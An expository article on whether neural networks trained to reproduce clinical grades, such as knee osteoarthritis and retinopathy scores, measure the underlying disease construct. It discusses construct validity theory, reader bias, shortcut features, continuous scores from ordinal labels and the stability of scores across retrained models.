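# Whether a model trained to reproduce a clinical score measures the same construct as that score

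## Clinical scores, constructs and what a model learns from grades

A clinical score is a grade that a clinician assigns by applying a written scale to a patient or an image. For example, radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4, and pathologists grade liver scarring. A learned score is the number that a neural network gives for an image after training on such grades, or on a related target such as patient-reported pain. If a radiologist and a network both give the same knee radiograph a 2, their agreement does not show that the two scores measure the same thing. The radiologist may have seen a small bone spur at the edge of the joint, while the network's output may depend on bone density, which changes with age, or on a lead marker that one hospital places beside the knee.

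The construct is the property that both the clinical score and the model's output should reflect, here the severity of osteoarthritis. Readers of a plain radiograph cannot see it directly. Cartilage does not show on the image, so they infer its loss from the width of the gap between the bones. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and the definition also applies in medicine if an image replaces the test.

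A score is valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. Its reliability is the share of its variation that is not random error, which researchers estimate by having the same images read more than once. A score can have one without the other. Schiphof, de Klerk and colleagues (2008), in *Good reliability, questionable validity of 25 different classification criteria of knee osteoarthritis*, found only moderate associations between the criteria and pain, obesity and other symptoms and risk factors.

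### Four clinical scales

Most researchers who grade knee osteoarthritis use the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, published in 1957. The reader looks for osteophytes (bony spurs at the joint margin), narrowing of the joint space, sclerosis (hardened bone) and deformed bone ends. Grade 2 is usually the threshold for having the disease. The original wording, reprinted in *A proposed modification to the Kellgren and Lawrence classification for knee osteoarthritis*, defines grade 2 as definite osteophytes with possible narrowing, but some later groups dropped the narrowing. Schiphof, Boers and Bierma-Zeinstra (2008), in *Differences in descriptions of Kellgren and Lawrence grades of knee osteoarthritis*, found that large cohort studies used different descriptions of the grades, and that some changed their own during follow-up. Schiphof, de Klerk and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of different descriptions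 of the Kellgren and Lawrence classification criteria*, found that the choice of description changed which knees counted as grade 1 or higher. Knees at the low end of the scale are also the hardest to grade from an image, because grades 0 and 1 look almost alike, as *Review of CNN-Based Approaches for Preprocessing, Segmentation and Classification of Knee Osteoarthritis* points out.

Plus disease is abnormal widening and twisting of the vessels at the back of the eye in retinopathy of prematurity, a disorder of the retinal blood vessels in premature babies. Its presence strongly influences the decision to treat. Clinicians judge it against a standard photograph, without a numerical cut-off for width or twisting, and they use "pre-plus" for vessels that look abnormal but are less abnormal than those in the photograph.

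The Mayo Endoscopic Subscore grades the lining of the bowel in ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the colon. It is the endoscopic part of the Mayo score, which also covers stool frequency, rectal bleeding and the physician's overall assessment. The grade describes a whole examination, and readers usually base it on the worst stretch of bowel they see.

Pathologists use the NASH Clinical Research Network scale on liver biopsies from patients with non-alcoholic steatohepatitis (NASH), a fatty liver disease with inflammation and cell damage that specialists renamed MASH in 2023. An activity score adds up points for fat, inflammation and ballooning (swollen, damaged liver cells), and a separate stage describes fibrosis, or scarring. Drug trials depend on both. In its *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* (2020), PathAI asked the US Food and Drug Administration to consider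 its network for scoring biopsies. The letter cites the agency's draft guidance, under which a drug succeeds if steatohepatitis resolves without worse fibrosis, if fibrosis improves by at least one stage without a worse activity score, or if both happen. PathAI put the variability of a single pathologist's repeated readings at 15 to 50 per cent, and expected drug effects to fall in about the same range.

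| Scale | Image | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Kellgren-Lawrence grade | Frontal knee radiograph | 0: no narrowing or reactive change; 1: doubtful narrowing, possible spurs; 2: definite spurs, possible narrowing; 3: moderate spurs, definite narrowing, some sclerosis, possible deformity; 4: large spurs, marked narrowing, severe sclerosis, definite deformity |
| Plus disease | Photograph of an infant's retina | None; pre-plus; plus |
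| Mayo Endoscopic Subscore | Endoscopy video of the colon | 0: normal or inactive; 1: redness, fainter vessel pattern, slight fragility; 2: marked redness, no vessel pattern, fragility, erosions; 3: spontaneous bleeding, ulcers |
| NASH activity score | Liver tissue, general stain | Fat 0–3, lobular inflammation 0–3, ballooning 0–2; total 0–8 |
| NASH fibrosis stage | Liver tissue, stain for scar tissue | 0: none; 1: around the small vessels of the lobule or around the portal tracts; 2: both; 3: bridges of scar between regions; 4: cirrhosis |

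### What training on grades produces

Write the grade that a reader gives to an image X as

S = T + b(X) + e

Here T is the severity in grade units. The term b(X) is the readers' shared bias, the average amount by which they grade images like X above or below the severity. The term e is random error, which averages zero over all the cases that look like X and all the readers who might grade them. It includes a reader's wavering between grades 1 and 2 and the part of the disease that the film does not show. Grades stop at 0 and 4, so errors at the ends of the scale can go only one way. Any average error this causes depends on the image and is included in b(X).

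A common way to train a network f is to adjust it until the average of (S − f(X))² is as small as possible. Let m(X) = E[S|X], the average grade among images that look like X. The average squared error then splits in two:

E[(S − f(X))²] = E[(S − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − f(X))²]

The cross term vanishes because S − m(X) averages zero for every X. Nothing in f affects the scatter of grades around their own average, so training can reduce only the distance between m(X) and f(X), which is zero when f equals m. Putting in the expression for S gives

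f*(X) = E[S|X] = E[T|X] + b(X)

With enough data, a flexible enough network and successful optimisation, f approaches f*, which is free of the readers' random error but keeps their shared habits. Changing the loss function does not remove these habits. A network that outputs a probability for each grade still learns them, because it approaches the readers' own distribution of grades.

In a hypothetical example, knees whose films look like the one at the start have an average severity of 1.6. Readers at one hospital count every visible spur, even doubtful ones, which adds 0.4 to their grades. Individual readings scatter by half a grade around the resulting average of 2.0, and the network converges on that average. Adding a hundred more readers from that hospital would remove the scatter from the labels but not the extra 0.4. If the same network had instead been trained on grades from a second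 hospital, whose readers subtract 0.2, it would have converged on 1.4 for the same film.

A grading habit that adds the same amount to every image's grade does little harm in a trial that compares biopsies before and after treatment, because it cancels when one grade is subtracted from the other. But a habit that depends on how the tissue looks does not cancel. If pathologists tended to see more ballooning in fatty tissue, a drug that removed only the fat would also seem to reduce ballooning, and a network trained on their grades would show the same false improvement.

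Reliability cannot be used to detect this, because readers who all graded the brightness of the film would agree almost perfectly. For readers who see only the film, the repeatable part of a grade is E[T|X] + b(X), which is also the quantity the network approaches. The correlation between two interchangeable readers equals the variance of that quantity divided by the variance of S. The review *Omega-3 Supplementation and Its Effects on Osteoarthritis* reports that Kellgren and Lawrence obtained a correlation of 0.83 between observers for the main joint of the knee. On the model above, 83 per cent of the variance in those grades was repeatable, but we cannot tell from the correlation how much of that was severity and how much was habit.

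More training images do not help either, because adding any function g(X) to T and subtracting it from b(X) leaves every grade unchanged. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, state the problem in general form. If o is everything observed, including labels, and z is a hidden attribute, then any rule q(z|o) linking them yields a joint distribution p(o)q(z|o) with the same observed part p(o). Even someone who knew p(o) exactly could not tell from it which rule is correct. To separate severity from habit, a researcher must add an assumption or a different kind of evidence, such as cartilage thickness on a magnetic resonance scan.

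### Features outside the scale

Let Z be the features that the written scale mentions, which for the knee are spurs, narrowing, sclerosis and deformity. Suppose that the readers saw only the image and graded on Z alone, and that all of Z remains visible in the file that the network receives. Then E[S|X] = E[S|Z]. Once Z is known, the lead marker adds nothing to the prediction of the grade, even if marker and grade are associated across the population, so an ideal model would not use the marker.

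Networks can easily learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the construct. If most of the severe cases came from one hospital, that hospital's marker on the images predicts a high grade in the training data, and a network can fit this large, bright object more easily than a spur a few pixels wide. Accuracy on test images may not reveal the shortcut because, as Mukundan and colleagues note, randomly splitting one dataset can leave the same artefact in both the training and test sets.

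If the readers knew the patient's history, H, their habit becomes b(X, H), and the network, which receives only X, approaches E[T|X] + E[b(X, H)|X]. For example, readers may lean towards grade 2 when they know that the patient is seventy and in pain. Bone density on the film carries information about age, so the ideal model uses bone density to help predict the readers' grades. Bone density is then also a shortcut, but better training on the same labels would only strengthen the model's reliance on it.

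Study protocols differ in whether graders see clinical data. In *Risk factors associated with knee osteoarthritis severity*, two radiologists graded without access to clinical data, so it could not influence their grades. The same protocol recorded the higher grade of the patient's two knees. Labels of this kind would also affect what a model learns, because a network given only one knee as input would do best by guessing at the state of the other.

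Low resolution has a similar effect. Radiologists read films thousands of pixels across, while many networks receive a copy reduced to a few hundred. The best prediction from the reduced image X′ is E[S|X′]. If a small spur is lost in the reduction, the prediction depends more on visible features that tend to accompany spurs, such as the outline of the soft tissue, which reflects body weight. The same problem occurs in colonoscopy when the grade describes a whole video but the network receives single frames.

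The remedy depends on the cause. Training on films from hospitals where the marker and severity are unrelated would remove the benefit of using the marker. Correcting for the influence of clinical history requires new grades from readers without access to it, and recovering lost spurs requires a larger input image. A network's use of a feature outside the scale therefore does not by itself mean that training went wrong, since the labels or the input may be at fault.

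### Three claims about a learned score

High agreement between a model and clinicians can support three different claims: that the model reproduces the clinical score, that it measures the construct behind the score, and that it predicts an outcome such as knee replacement.

Reproduction of the score is the easiest claim to establish. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers average the discrepancy between the model's output and the label over held-out images to estimate the expected error on new ones. It gives three conditions that together are sufficient for this estimate: the test images must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. All three concern sampling. The expected error measures distance from the score S and does not depend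 on the construct T, so a network can reach the lowest error the labels permit while reproducing every habit of the readers who assigned them. The paper holds that any conclusion beyond expected error needs further assumptions, each supported separately.

Predicting an outcome well does not show that a score measures the intended construct. A score that tracked age through bone density might predict knee replacement fairly well and still be a poor measure of osteoarthritis. Mukundan and colleagues make the same point about a hiring system. Predicting accurately how long employees will stay does not show that the system measures diligence, because people also leave over working conditions and better offers.

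Conversely, a faithful measure of joint damage may poorly predict what patients care about. The review *The discordance between clinical and radiographic knee osteoarthritis* reports one study in which radiographic grade and knee pain had a correlation of 0.43, or about 18 per cent of shared variance. In another study it covers, osteophytes were associated with a history of knee pain, with an odds ratio of 5.0. The odds ratio for joint space narrowing alone was 2.13 (confidence interval 0.78 to 5.87), which is compatible with no association. The higher Kellgren-Lawrence grades depend heavily on narrowing. A weak association with pain is therefore evidence against a learned score only if the construct is defined to include pain.

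### Two accounts of validity

The claim about the construct is the hard one, and psychologists have argued for seventy years over what it means. Cronbach and Meehl held that making clear what something is means setting out the laws in which it occurs. They called the interlocking system of such laws a nomological network. Some of the laws connect constructs with one another, and at least some must involve things people can observe. A researcher supports the claim that a test measures a construct by deriving predictions from the network and checking them.

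Their example is an imaginary test of proneness to anxiety. It correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam, 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Later writers call such correlations with other measures of the same construct convergent evidence. The test correlates negligibly with social class and vocational aim, which makes it fairly safe to reject the alternative explanation that it measures academic ambition. Weak correlation with measures of things the score should not reflect is discriminant evidence.

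For a learned knee score, the network of expectations would include a strong relation to cartilage loss on magnetic resonance images, a moderate relation to pain, higher values in knees that later need replacement, and no relation to scanner type among patients of equal severity. A failed prediction is hard to interpret because, as Cronbach and Meehl observe, when two measures of one construct do not correlate as expected, the fault may lie in either measure or in the formulation of the construct. Users must also share the network. Someone who uses "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault and someone who includes repressed hostility will draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, as will a rheumatologist who counts pain as part of osteoarthritis and one who means only damage to the joint.

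Cronbach and Meehl also denied that the criterion has automatic authority over the test. People first judged temperature by touch, and they checked the thermometer against touch. Once they found that the mercury column gave steadier readings and more regular laws, the thermometer replaced touch as the standard. A network that grades more consistently than any radiologist does not earn the same standing by consistency alone, because its output is fitted to the readers' grades, whereas mercury expands regardless of what the hand feels. The network can improve on the readers by removing e, but it would need another source of information to correct b(X).

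The weakness of this account is that indicators can correlate for the wrong reasons. Mukundan and colleagues warn that several indicators may agree because they share the same institutional bias. Knee replacement is also a less independent check than it looks if the surgeon consults the radiologist's grade before deciding to operate. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers who speak of construct validity follow the 1955 recommendations, so that the construct validity of many popular measures in psychology remains unknown.

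Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the test's outcomes. They concluded that research on validity should examine the processes by which the attribute affects the score, not the attribute's relations with other attributes. Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (online copy of 2017), argues the case at length and separates validity, a property of a test, from validation, the activity of finding out whether the test has that property.

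The dissertation also rejects classical test theory's true score as an account of measurement. The theory defines this score as the average over imagined repetitions of a test, with the person's memory wiped in between. If readers with common habits graded a film this way, the average would be E[T|X] + b(X), so the true score would include the effect of those habits. T in the equation therefore has to stand for severity itself.

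On the causal account, a learned score measures severity only if worse disease changes the bone and cartilage, these change the pixels, and the pixels change the output. A score that depends only on a hospital's marker on the film fails this requirement, however well it correlates with severity, because a knee could deteriorate for ten years without changing the score. The correlations that Cronbach and Meehl asked for might not reveal this failure if all the data came from places where the marker and the disease occurred together. Testing the model on edited images, or on a series of films of one knee over time, would reveal it.

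The definition also admits very poor measures, because Borsboom holds that validity is not a matter of degree and leaves the question of how well a test measures to the technical literature. If disease caused a twentieth of the variation in a score and the scanner caused the rest, the score would satisfy both conditions but be too poor a measure to use. Cronbach and Meehl are more helpful here because they showed how to set bounds on the share of variance that belongs to the construct. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge. A correlation of 0.40 between a creativity test and an arithmetic test then means that at least 16 per cent of the reliable variance is irrelevant. A correlation of 0.60 with a relevant laboratory task suggests that at least 36 per cent is relevant, which puts the relevant share between 36 and 84 per cent. The method needs a variable unrelated to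 the construct, so age would not work for knee osteoarthritis, which becomes more common with age.

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the causal account as complementary to an argument-based one, in which validity is a property of how a score is interpreted or used, not of the instrument. In their view, the causal account defines what must be true, and the argument provides the grounds for believing it. The same distinction works for the network of expected relations, and it is the most useful way to read the two accounts when the score comes from an image.

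Some scales meet the requirement that the attribute exist more easily than others. Mukundan and colleagues name diabetic retinopathy as a favourable case because it is a clinically defined condition with visible signs in the retina. Liver fibrosis, which the pathologist sees as scar tissue on the slide, is similar. The NASH activity score is more doubtful. A biopsy with 3 points for fat, 1 for inflammation and 0 for ballooning totals 4, as does one with 1, 1 and 2. Under the draft guidance that PathAI cites, only the second patient could enter a late-stage trial, because entry requires at least one point each for inflammation and ballooning. If the total does not reflect a single property of the liver, a network trained on it can at best measure the sum of three properties, weighted as the scale's designers chose.

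## Training a continuous score from grades, and checking that retraining gives the same one

A written scale has only a few steps, so a knee can deteriorate for years and still be a grade 2. To follow such changes, researchers train the network on whole grades but turn its output into a continuous number, such as 2.3. In *Leveraging deep learning to infer continuous predictions from ordinal labels*, Hoebel, Lemay and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of doing this: ordinary classification, ordinal classification, regression and twin networks.

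### From class probabilities to one number

An ordinary classifier for a scale with K grades, numbered 0 to K − 1, outputs a probability p_k for each grade k. Its usual training loss, cross-entropy, is small when the network gives a high probability to the grade that the reader chose. The continuous score is the sum of the grades weighted by their probabilities:

score = 0·p₀ + 1·p₁ + … + (K − 1)·p_(K−1)

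Suppose that a network gives an infant's retina probabilities of 0.1 for normal (0), 0.7 for pre-plus (1) and 0.2 for plus disease (2). The score is (0.7 × 1) + (0.2 × 2) = 1.1. An eye with probabilities of 0.45, 0 and 0.55 also scores 1.1. The first eye probably has moderately abnormal vessels, while the second is either healthy or seriously affected, because its probability of pre-plus is 0. The standard deviation of the grade is 0.54 for the first eye and 0.99 for the second, so a user who sees it beside the score can tell the two eyes apart.

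Cross-entropy ignores the order of the grades. *DOSE* (2026) makes the general complaint that most clinical severity scales are ordered while the losses that researchers typically fit to them are not. Ordinal classification replaces the single choice among K grades with K − 1 yes-or-no questions: is the grade above 0, is it above 1, and so on. The score is the sum of the probabilities of "yes":

score = P(S > 0) + P(S > 1) + … + P(S > K − 2)

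For the eye with probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, this is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 again. The two formulas always give the same result for the same probabilities, because an image of grade k lies above exactly k of the thresholds.

If the network answers each question separately, its answers can contradict one another, for example with a probability of 0.4 that the grade is above 0 and 0.5 that it is above 1. Hoebel's group used a method called CORAL, which prevents this by computing one number z from the image and comparing it with a fixed threshold for each question:

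P(S > r) = σ(z − θ_r), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

*Look at What Matters* (2026) applies the same formula to diabetic retinopathy, with z as a weighted sum of fourteen scores for the presence of different lesion patterns. Since the thresholds are the same for every image, all images with a score of 1.1 have the same three probabilities. The network cannot represent real doubt between normal and plus, such as the split of 0.45, 0 and 0.55, unless the two thresholds coincide. If they did, every image would have zero probability of being pre-plus.

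A user of such a model could also report z itself. It ranks the images in the same order as the summed score but spaces them differently. With thresholds at 0 and 4, z values of 2, 4, 6 and 8 give summed scores of 1.00, 1.48, 1.88 and 1.98. The equal step from 6 to 8 adds only 0.10 to the summed score, so a patient who gets worse near the top of that scale will seem almost unchanged. Using z avoids this ceiling, but its unit comes from the assumed shape of σ and has no clinical meaning.

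In regression, the network outputs a single number and learns by reducing the squared error described in the previous section. Squared error treats the step from grade 0 to grade 1 as equal to the step from grade 3 to grade 4.

All three methods ideally give the average grade, E[S|X]. The two sums approach it if the probabilities are correct, because a probability-weighted sum of grades is an average grade. CORAL reaches it only if readers' grades follow its formula. In practice the methods differ because data are limited and networks often put too much probability on a single grade.

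### Distance from normal images

A twin network, also called a Siamese network, compares two images. Li, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Siamese neural networks for continuous disease severity evaluation and change detection*, trained one on retinal photographs and another on knee radiographs. Two copies of a network with identical weights turn images X₁ and X₂ into short lists of numbers, G(X₁) and G(X₂), with three numbers for retinas and five for knees. The output is the distance D between the lists. The label Y is 0 if the two images have the same grade and 1 if they have different grades, and the loss for a pair is

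L = (1 − Y)·D² + Y·max(0, m − D)²

Pairs with different grades add nothing to the loss once their distance exceeds the margin m, which Li's group set at 2.0. To score a new image, they took the median of its distances from ten randomly chosen normal images.

This loss doesn't depend on the order of the grades, because a pair with grades 0 and 1 has the same label as a pair with grades 0 and 4. Suppose that readers would give two images different grades with probability q, and that training could set the distance D between each pair freely. The average loss, (1 − q)D² + q(m − D)², is then smallest at D = qm. With m = 2, an image that readers would grade differently from a normal one half of the time should be at a distance of 1.0 from it, but a mild case and a severe case that nobody would call normal should both be at 2.0.

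Even so, the distances followed the order of the grades. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the images in the same order, was 0.87 between distance and Kellgren-Lawrence grade in 1,908 test knees, and 0.69 between distance and plus-disease category in 528 retinas. This is probably because neighbouring grades look alike. Readers often confuse 2 with 3 and 3 with 4, so the model places these pairs close together, and the grades line up in order with the normal images at one end. The distance also increased in 145 of 176 knees whose grade went up between two visits, and in 51 of the 52 whose grade went up by two or more.

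However, the distance measures only how much a film differs from normal films, and that difference can be unrelated to arthritis. Li and colleagues argue that if the network had mainly learned differences between patients or in imaging technique, its distances would have been unrelated to the experts' severity ranking. This is a good argument against features unrelated to severity, but a shortcut such as a marker from the hospital with the sickest patients would also correlate with the ranking.

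### Where the order within a grade comes from

Every image that a reader calls grade 2 has the same training target, whichever method is used. The labels can therefore order images within a grade only where readers disagree. If seven in ten readers would call an image grade 2 and the rest would call it grade 3, its average grade is 2.3. If all of them would call it grade 2, the average is exactly 2, whether the disease has only just reached that grade or is well advanced within it. An ideal model's score would rise near the boundaries between grades and stay flat in between. Some inconsistency among readers therefore helps, because with perfectly consistent readers the score would jump from one grade to the next with no values in between.

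The average is an imperfect guide even near a boundary between grades. A healthy knee on a blurred film may also average 0.3, because readers who misjudge a grade 0 can only grade it too high.

Any further order comes from the network and the images. Research on classifiers suggests that images with the same label can still be ordered, but that the order may have nothing to do with severity. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) showed that as training continues, the internal representations of training images with the same label move towards a single point. If they merged completely, there would be nothing left to order, but Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) found in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that the representations stay distinct. They took a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, merged the classes in pairs, and trained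 a network on the five merged labels. The representations formed five clusters, each containing two smaller ones that matched the original classes. Using these smaller clusters, the researchers recovered the ten classes with 93 per cent accuracy on test images, though the network had never been given the ten labels.

One of the merged classes consisted of aeroplanes and dogs, so the differences that survived within a label were those in how the images looked. In knees of the same grade, these could include joint space width, but also body size or film exposure. Ordinal training does not settle how knees are ordered within a grade. *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation* (2026) cites a proof that under ordinal regression the class averages fall on one line in order of rank, but this covers only the order between grades.

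Li's group tested the order within grades directly. Experts had compared 100 retinal photographs and 100 knee radiographs in pairs, which gave a full ranking of each set. The rank correlation between distance and this ranking was 0.87 for retinas and 0.89 for knees. Correlations this high could arise without a continuous score. If the experts' ranking never crossed a grade boundary, a model that output only the correct grade would reach about 0.98 for the knees, which included 20 of each grade, and about 0.90 for the retinas, which included 54 normal, 31 pre-plus and 15 plus.

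The correlations within each grade are more informative. They were 0.41, 0.36 and 0.60 for normal, pre-plus and plus retinas, and 0.65, 0.41, 0.51, 0.45 and 0.56 for knees of grades 0 to 4. With only 20 knees in a grade, the true correlation behind a measured 0.41 could be anywhere from about zero to about 0.7. But all eight were positive, which would happen by chance about once in 256 times if the networks' scores were unrelated to the experts' ordering within a grade. The networks had learned some of that ordering but missed much of it.

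Researchers can also collect the missing order directly, by having readers compare images. *DOSE* proposes training on a limited number of these comparisons, without absolute grades as targets. Li's group notes that readers tend to agree more on which of two images is worse than on the grade of either. The comparisons would still reflect any habit that the readers share.

### The comparison on retinas, knees and mammograms

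Hoebel's group trained all four kinds of model on three datasets: 5,611 retinal photographs in three grades, 14,273 knee radiographs in five grades, and 83,034 mammograms that radiologists had sorted into four classes of breast density. They tested the scores against finer measures than the training labels. Five experts ranked 100 retinal photographs, and three experts ranked 100 knee radiographs. For 1,892 mammograms, the group used the output of Volpara, a commercial program that estimates the volume of dense tissue with a physical model of the X-ray image.

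They also trained each model with and without Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network, normally only during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this when the model makes predictions. The same image passes through the network 50 times, with different parts switched off each time, and the prediction is the average of the 50 outputs.

The table gives the Spearman correlation between score and ranking, without and then with Monte Carlo dropout.

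| Method | Retina | Knee | Breast density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-class classification | 0.84, 0.94 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Ordinal classification | 0.91, 0.94 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.90, 0.91 |
| Regression | 0.85, 0.89 | 0.86, 0.88 | 0.91, 0.93 |
| Twin network | 0.88, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.88 | 0.92, 0.93 |

The multi-class retinal model improved the most, from 0.84 (± 0.07) to 0.94 (± 0.02). Without dropout, its scores formed plateaus close to whole grades. In a separate set of 467 retinal photographs that five raters had scored from 1 to 9, most images rated 1 to 3 received scores near 0, and images rated 4 received scores across the whole range. The plateaus are partly expected from the labels, since readers agree that the mildest eyes are normal. The scatter at rating 4 is a fault, probably caused by overconfidence near a boundary between grades, where a small difference between images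 moves nearly all the probability from one grade to the next. Averaging 50 slightly different outputs smooths these jumps.

Hoebel and colleagues conclude that models that use the order of the grades outperform ordinary multi-class classification. The retinal results support this for ordinal classification and much less for regression, but the knee results do not support it. Without dropout, ordinal classification scored 0.85 on knees, against 0.86 for multi-class classification, and the eight knee intervals (±0.04 to ±0.07) all overlap. The paper describes every improvement from dropout as statistically significant, but the p-values come from t-tests on 500 random resamplings of the same test images. With enough resamplings, any difference would become significant, so the intervals are the safer guide.

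The knee ranking was the one Li's group collected, with 20 knees in each grade. Correct grades alone could reach 0.98 on it, and every model scored lower. The retinal figure of 0.94 is more impressive. If those 100 photographs had the same mix of grades as in the earlier study, the score did better than the three grades could even if all were assigned correctly, so it must have captured some of the order within grades.

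A conventional accuracy test would have missed most of this. Hoebel's group also measured how well each score separated plus disease from the milder categories, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen image with plus disease scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. All eight retinal models had an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99.

The mammograms provide the best evidence, because Volpara's physical estimate of density does not depend on readers' opinions. The radiologists' density classes had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with Volpara, compared with 0.803 for the classes predicted by the multi-class model with dropout and 0.90 for the same model's continuous score. (The paper also gives 0.91 for the continuous score, but that is a Pearson correlation with the logarithm of the Volpara reading, so it is not comparable.) A model trained on radiologists'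 classes therefore agreed with Volpara more closely than the radiologists did. Training averages out the random error of individual readings, which probably explains much of the increase from 0.73 to 0.803, and the finer scale of the continuous score accounts for the increase to 0.90.

Volpara and the network both used mammograms of the same breast, so an image feature that caused similar errors in both would raise their correlation. Breast density is also an unusually favourable construct because it is an amount of tissue that a physical model can estimate, whereas no program computes the severity of osteoarthritis from a knee film in this way.

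### Training the model again

The intervals in that comparison reflect the choice of test images but not the variation from training each model again. Training starts from random weights or presents the images in a random order, so a different random seed (the number that fixes these choices) gives a different network. If the order of scores within a grade comes from the network, it could change from one training run to the next.

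Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, turns this concern into a requirement called measurement stability. Take all the models that a training procedure could equally well have produced, and all the conditions under which the quantity of interest keeps its meaning, such as different scanners. The measurement is stable if, for every observation o, every condition c and every pair of models m₁ and m₂,

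m₁(o, c) ≈ m₂(o, c)

The original formula also lets each model turn the observation into features in its own way. The sign ≈ means equality up to changes of scale that do not matter for the quantity. Two thermometers, one in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit, agree in this sense. Two twin networks may likewise produce distances on different scales, and a user can still compare the ranks. A score in Kellgren-Lawrence units cannot be rescaled this way, because 2.3 from one model should mean the same as 2.3 from another.

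The test is to train several models by the same procedure, score the same new images with each, and plot the difference between two models' scores against severity. An even scatter around zero is random variation between runs, which averaging several models will reduce. A slope or a curve is more serious, because the same change in severity then produces different changes in score. For example, model A might score mild knees at 1.0 and severe knees at 3.0, while model B scores them at 1.3 and 2.7. The average difference over equal numbers of mild and severe knees is zero, but a patient who goes from mild to severe gains 2.0 points on A and 1.4 on B. The horizontal axis should show a reference reading or the average of the models. Plotting A − B against A alone produces a slope even if the differences are pure noise, because A's errors appear on both axes.

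The researcher should also compare the models within each grade. On a set with 20 knees of each grade, two models that agreed on every knee's grade but ordered the knees randomly within each grade would still have an overall rank correlation of 0.96.

Žliobaitė trained two linear models to estimate air temperature from a public dataset of sensor readings. Both used absolute and relative humidity, and each also used two chemical sensors that the other did not. She trained them on the first 60 per cent of the record, skipped the next 20 per cent and tested them on the rest. The models had similar errors, similar calibration (how often the true value fell within the predicted range) and similar sensitivity to added noise, but the difference between their estimates changed systematically with the true temperature. In her view, this means that neither output counts as a measurement of temperature,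 and the test gives no grounds for preferring either model.

The example shows the pattern to look for, but it is weaker evidence about retraining than it may seem. She does not give the size of the disagreement in degrees. Fitting a linear model twice to the same data gives the same model, so the disagreement came from the choice of sensors, not from chance in training. It is debatable whether models with different inputs count as products of the same procedure. A closer parallel in medicine would be two hospitals training networks on different views of the knee and reporting both outputs under the same name.

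*Individual predictions matter* (Zech, Forde and Littman, 2019) measured the effect of chance by training a network for chest radiographs 50 times, changing only the order of the training images. For pneumonia, the AUC on 22,433 test images averaged 0.760, and the central 95 per cent of the models fell within a band 0.023 wide. Predictions for single images varied far more. Across all 14 findings, the gap between the highest and lowest percentile that an image received averaged 43 points, and one radiograph ranged from the 48th to the 95th percentile of pneumonia risk. These gaps are between the most extreme of 50 models, so two models would typically differ by less. Averaging the predictions of ten models at a time reduced the relative spread from 0.543 to 0.169, almost exactly the factor of √10 expected from independent random errors.

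Later work found the same with newer networks. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 models for each of 20 combinations of dataset and network type, varying only the starting weights of the last layer. All but two of the 1,000 models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best of their group. Yet the share of images on which at least one model disagreed with the others ranged from 1.2 per cent for blood cells to 50 per cent for breast ultrasound with one network type. Larger networks gave more consistent predictions where they were also more accurate, but otherwise made little difference. These studies examined diagnoses, and comparable figures for continuous severity scores would be more useful here.

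Variation between training runs also affects comparisons between methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) includes this variation in the usual calculation and shows by simulation that researchers then need stronger evidence to claim that one model is better. A difference such as 0.86 against 0.89 on 100 knees might disappear if the models were retrained. Monte Carlo dropout can't replace retraining as a check, because all 50 passes use the weights from a single run.

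A training procedure is underspecified when the training data and the accuracy test do not determine which of several different models it will produce. The differences between these models may appear only on unfamiliar images. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compares ten models for diabetic retinopathy that differed only in their random starting weights at the last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A retraining test should therefore include images from equipment that is absent from the training data.

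### Stable agreement on the wrong quantity

A score that stays the same every time the model is retrained might still not measure severity. Each model trained on the same grades learns the readers' shared habits and may rely on the same shortcuts. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that all 50 models in a group misclassified, so comparing the models could not reveal those errors. Averaging more models makes the score more stable but does not remove the errors they share.

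A stricter test changes the source of the labels as well as the seed. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *Learning a Continuous Sepsis Severity Score Without Hour-by-Hour Supervision*. They used 43 measurements from each hour in intensive care, rather than images or clinicians' grades, and trained a network to give patients who died a higher total score than patients who survived. They trained separate models on 29,116 patients in Massachusetts and 7,691 in Georgia.

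Models from the same hospital system that differed only in their seed had rank correlations of 0.78 in Massachusetts and 0.79 in Georgia. Between the two systems, the correlation fell to 0.56 and 0.63, depending on whose patients the models scored. The gap was wider over the course of a single patient's illness, which is what a doctor at the bedside would follow. The two systems' averaged scores, compared hour by hour, had a median correlation within a patient of 0.54 for the Massachusetts patients and 0.59 for those in Georgia. The corresponding ceilings, from comparing half of a system's models with the other half, were 0.92 and 0.90. The two scores moved in opposite directions for about one patient in seven.

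Such differences did not show up in predictive accuracy. In Georgia, the averaged score and a network trained directly on deaths predicted mortality about equally well (AUCs of 0.765 and 0.768), but the rank correlation between them was only 0.43.

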